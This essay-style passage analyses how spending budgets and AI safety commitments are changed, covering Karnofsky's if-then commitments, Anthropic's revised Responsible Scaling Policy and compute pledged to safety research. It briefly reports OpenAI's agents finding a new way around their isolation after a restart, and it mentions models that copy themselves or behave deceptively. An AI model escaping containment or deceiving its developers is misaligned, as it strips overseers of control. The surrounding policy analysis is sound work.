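A well-written budget allows for the surprises its issuer can foresee, because its triggers define what happens in each case. The rule for changes covers the surprises the issuer could not foresee, and every possible rule has a drawback when the original terms turn out to be wrong.

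Suppose the company finds a mistake in the terms on day 14 of the 30-day budget. If the terms are too tight, for example because an urgent security fix breaks the tests that unlock the second tranche, each day of delay costs 100 dollars. If they are too loose, the agent wastes 40 dollars a day. Assume two signatures take half a day to get, an outside approver takes two days, and the waiting period lasts three days.

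| Rule | Cost if the terms are too tight | Cost if they are too loose | How staff could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change until expiry | $1,600 | $640 | Opening a second budget for the same work |
| Two signatures | $50 | $20 | Asking two people who share the same deadline |
| Waiting period | $300 | $120 | Filing a request every month in case they need it |
| Outside approver | $200 and a fee | $80 and a fee | Giving the approver a one-sided account |
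| Tighten at once, loosen after three days | $300 | $0 | Filing requests to loosen in advance |

These amounts are invented, and the order would change if a day's delay cost five dollars or if an approver took a week.

Allowing no changes is the best way to resist pressure, but any mistake in the budget then lasts until the budget ends. The same mistake found on day 14 of a one-year budget would cost 35,100 dollars, so this rule suits short budgets. It also has to cover new budgets for the same job, or the team will ask for one instead.

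Requiring a second signature takes little effort, but it adds protection only if the second person would sometimes refuse when the first agrees. Two engineers who report to the manager demanding the release are likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. A waiting period helps against pressure that fades. A team that wants 200 dollars on Friday for a Monday demonstration may no longer need it by Tuesday. But if the money is for fixing a security hole, the team will still need it on Tuesday, and the delay makes the problem worse. Requests should lapse if unused within a few days, so that staff can't keep one ready all month.

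An outside approver isn't under the team's deadline but usually knows less about the work, and may depend on the team to explain it. An approver whose income comes mostly from the company also has a reason to agree to changes.

The last rule treats the two kinds of mistake differently because the company can always release money later, but it can't recover money the agent has spent or data it has deleted. However, anyone who can tighten the budget can also stop the work, and a mistaken freeze would take three days to undo. One remedy is to have a single employee's freeze end after a day unless a second employee confirms it.

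For the 1,000-dollar grant, a combination of rules would work better than any single one. One employee could freeze unspent funds immediately. Loosening a trigger or a limit would require two signatures and a three-day wait, and nobody could raise the total above 1,000 dollars before the month ended. Urgent fixes would go through the emergency procedure for production access, with money from the reserve. Changing any of these rules has to take at least as long as changing the budget, because otherwise an administrator could set the three-day wait to zero and loosen the budget immediately.

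### If-then commitments

Companies that train the most capable AI models have made similar promises, but these govern whether they may continue training or release a model, rather than the spending of a few hundred dollars. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains their form. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays release or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

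Karnofsky's main example is help with chemical and biological weapons. He considers someone with a college education, perhaps 50,000 dollars and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model meets the condition, which he calls a tripwire, if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

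People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can agree on this, because someone who thinks they will never arrive expects to pay for little more than the tests.

The tests are the difficult part, because nobody can run the real experiment of having someone build a weapon with a model's help. Developers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. These can show that a model is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but not that it is one. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory once tests show that the capability is near.

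A tranche stays locked until the evidence arrives, whereas a developer under the simplest form of if-then commitment continues until evidence shows that the tripwire is close. In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's policy changed this by requiring a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, so missing evidence counted against continuing.

Karnofsky also describes an escape clause that lets a developer stop keeping its commitment if a rival without one is close to building a more capable model. This protects careful developers from falling behind, but it also means that one serious rival that is less careful can release them from their limits. He didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thought regulation would eventually have to back those promises.

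### Anthropic's change to its pause promise

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this promise with narrower ones. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. Two of them apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

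| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards reduce risk as much as theirs |
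| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or close behind | No delay |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The original promise covered the third situation, in which a pause would set Anthropic back the most. Anthropic is also now more likely to continue when in doubt, because both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about other companies, and it accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

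In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The first is that the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, but it found that uncertain evidence did little to persuade others to act.

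The second reason is that governments moved slowly. The third is that one company may be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic quotes a report by RAND, a research organisation, that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

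The policy also sets out how it can be changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of the differences, by the day it takes effect. This process requires more than two signatures, but the Trust cannot veto a change and there is no waiting period. Anthropic lists three more versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so four took effect in about three months. Even thirty days' notice would let employees and outsiders object while the old terms still applied.

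Version 3.0 also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If its case for continuing depends largely on its models adding little to the risk that competitors already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and whose public version is significantly redacted. They can publish their disagreement, but the policy doesn't let them stop a release.

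### Learning or giving in

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky defends the new version in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them conclude such promises from AI companies are worthless.

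Both views can be right. The company followed its own procedure, and people who had relied on the pause had underestimated how soft, in Kornai's terms, the limit would be.

The strongest argument for revising is that some of the early terms were wrong. The 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level first set, didn't require the stricter safeguards, and made it a signal for further testing instead. It also moved from testing every three months to every six, because the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequency. Terms can also be wrong because they promise safeguards that nobody can build. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but preferred to change the policy openly.

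Those arguments support changing how a company measures danger more than they support dropping its response to that danger. Experience can show that a test was badly designed, but the problem of competition from less careful rivals was already known. Karnofsky had discussed it in 2024 and, by his account, Anthropic's own policy had allowed for it. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

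The problem may be real even though it was foreseeable. If pausing alone would raise the total risk, Anthropic was wrong to make the promise and would have been wrong to keep it. Whether a lone pause would raise the risk depends on how rivals would respond and how much a leading developer can do for everyone's safety. Neither side has much evidence on this, because Anthropic changed the promise before it had to act on it. The timing counts partly in Anthropic's favour, since no finished model was waiting for release on the new terms. But it also means that Anthropic removed the limit before anyone could see whether it would keep to it.

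*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a way to notice gradual loosening. Developers would act as if they had set their conditions several years ago. For example, they might act as if they had promised to pause once models behaved deceptively, which the paper argues has already happened. But whoever writes these conditions today knows which ones have since been met. A dated record of the reasons for each threshold would be more reliable. If the company later raises a threshold, readers can check whether the reasons have changed or the threshold has only become harder to obey.

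Few companies give outsiders enough information to make that comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. The scores cover written policies, not conduct, and predate version 3.0.

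The same study notes that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. Because the fine makes a precise promise more expensive to break, it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

A promise to stop also needs conditions for restarting. Fixing the known faults is a weak condition, because OpenAI's agents had found a new way around their isolation by the day after the July 2026 restart. A stronger condition would require an independent tester to search for new faults for a stated time and find none. The tester and the length of the search would be chosen before the pause begins.

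### Compute promised to safety research

A developer can also commit in advance to use part of its compute for safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions this pledge alongside a call by Bengio and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

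The words "to date" limit OpenAI's pledge to a share of the compute it had secured when it made the pledge. If a developer's compute doubled every year, a fifth of its starting amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. A pledge to provide a share of current compute would have grown with the total. The wording also doesn't set a yearly amount, so a developer could provide most of the compute at the end and still keep the pledge.

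In a model by the economist Gan, delivering compute for safety research late would lose much of its benefit. The developer in the model divides its compute among research that makes models more capable, safety research and paying customers. Safety discoveries lower the danger at every later stage, so the same share of compute is worth more early on. The reference case assumes that 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and that the developer reaches the most advanced stage in 18 months.

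Gan then moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period. Customers lose services worth about two months of the total. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% under one starting assumption, and from 25% to 14% under another. The effect of safety research is also assumed, so the results show how the choices interact, not how large the danger is.

Taking the compute from capability research instead would give safety work more time, but it would also delay better models and any compute freed when development ends. Taking it from customers is cheaper if they can use most of that freed compute. In one AI developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that when the share is this large, slowing capability research is cheaper. The 73% combines all these other uses, so it doesn't show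 how much went to safety.

Gan also uses the model to estimate the loss from committing too early. He compares a fixed safety share, chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works, with the share a fully informed regulator would choose from the same options. The fixed share does almost as well in most of the cases tested. The exception is safety research that also makes AI systems more capable, which changes the size of the loss. A developer could therefore fix the share now and state in advance that evidence of this side effect would be a reason to review it.

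Holding a developer to the safety share is harder. Gan cites work showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but telling safety research from capability research is more difficult, and some projects are both. Compute is also easy to move. In a 2026 filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its own as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Whoever controls the pool will have a paying use for the safety share every month. A developer that wants its pledge to bind could let an outside auditor decide which projects count, publish the amount used each quarter, and require the auditor's agreement before anyone moves any unused part of the share to other work.
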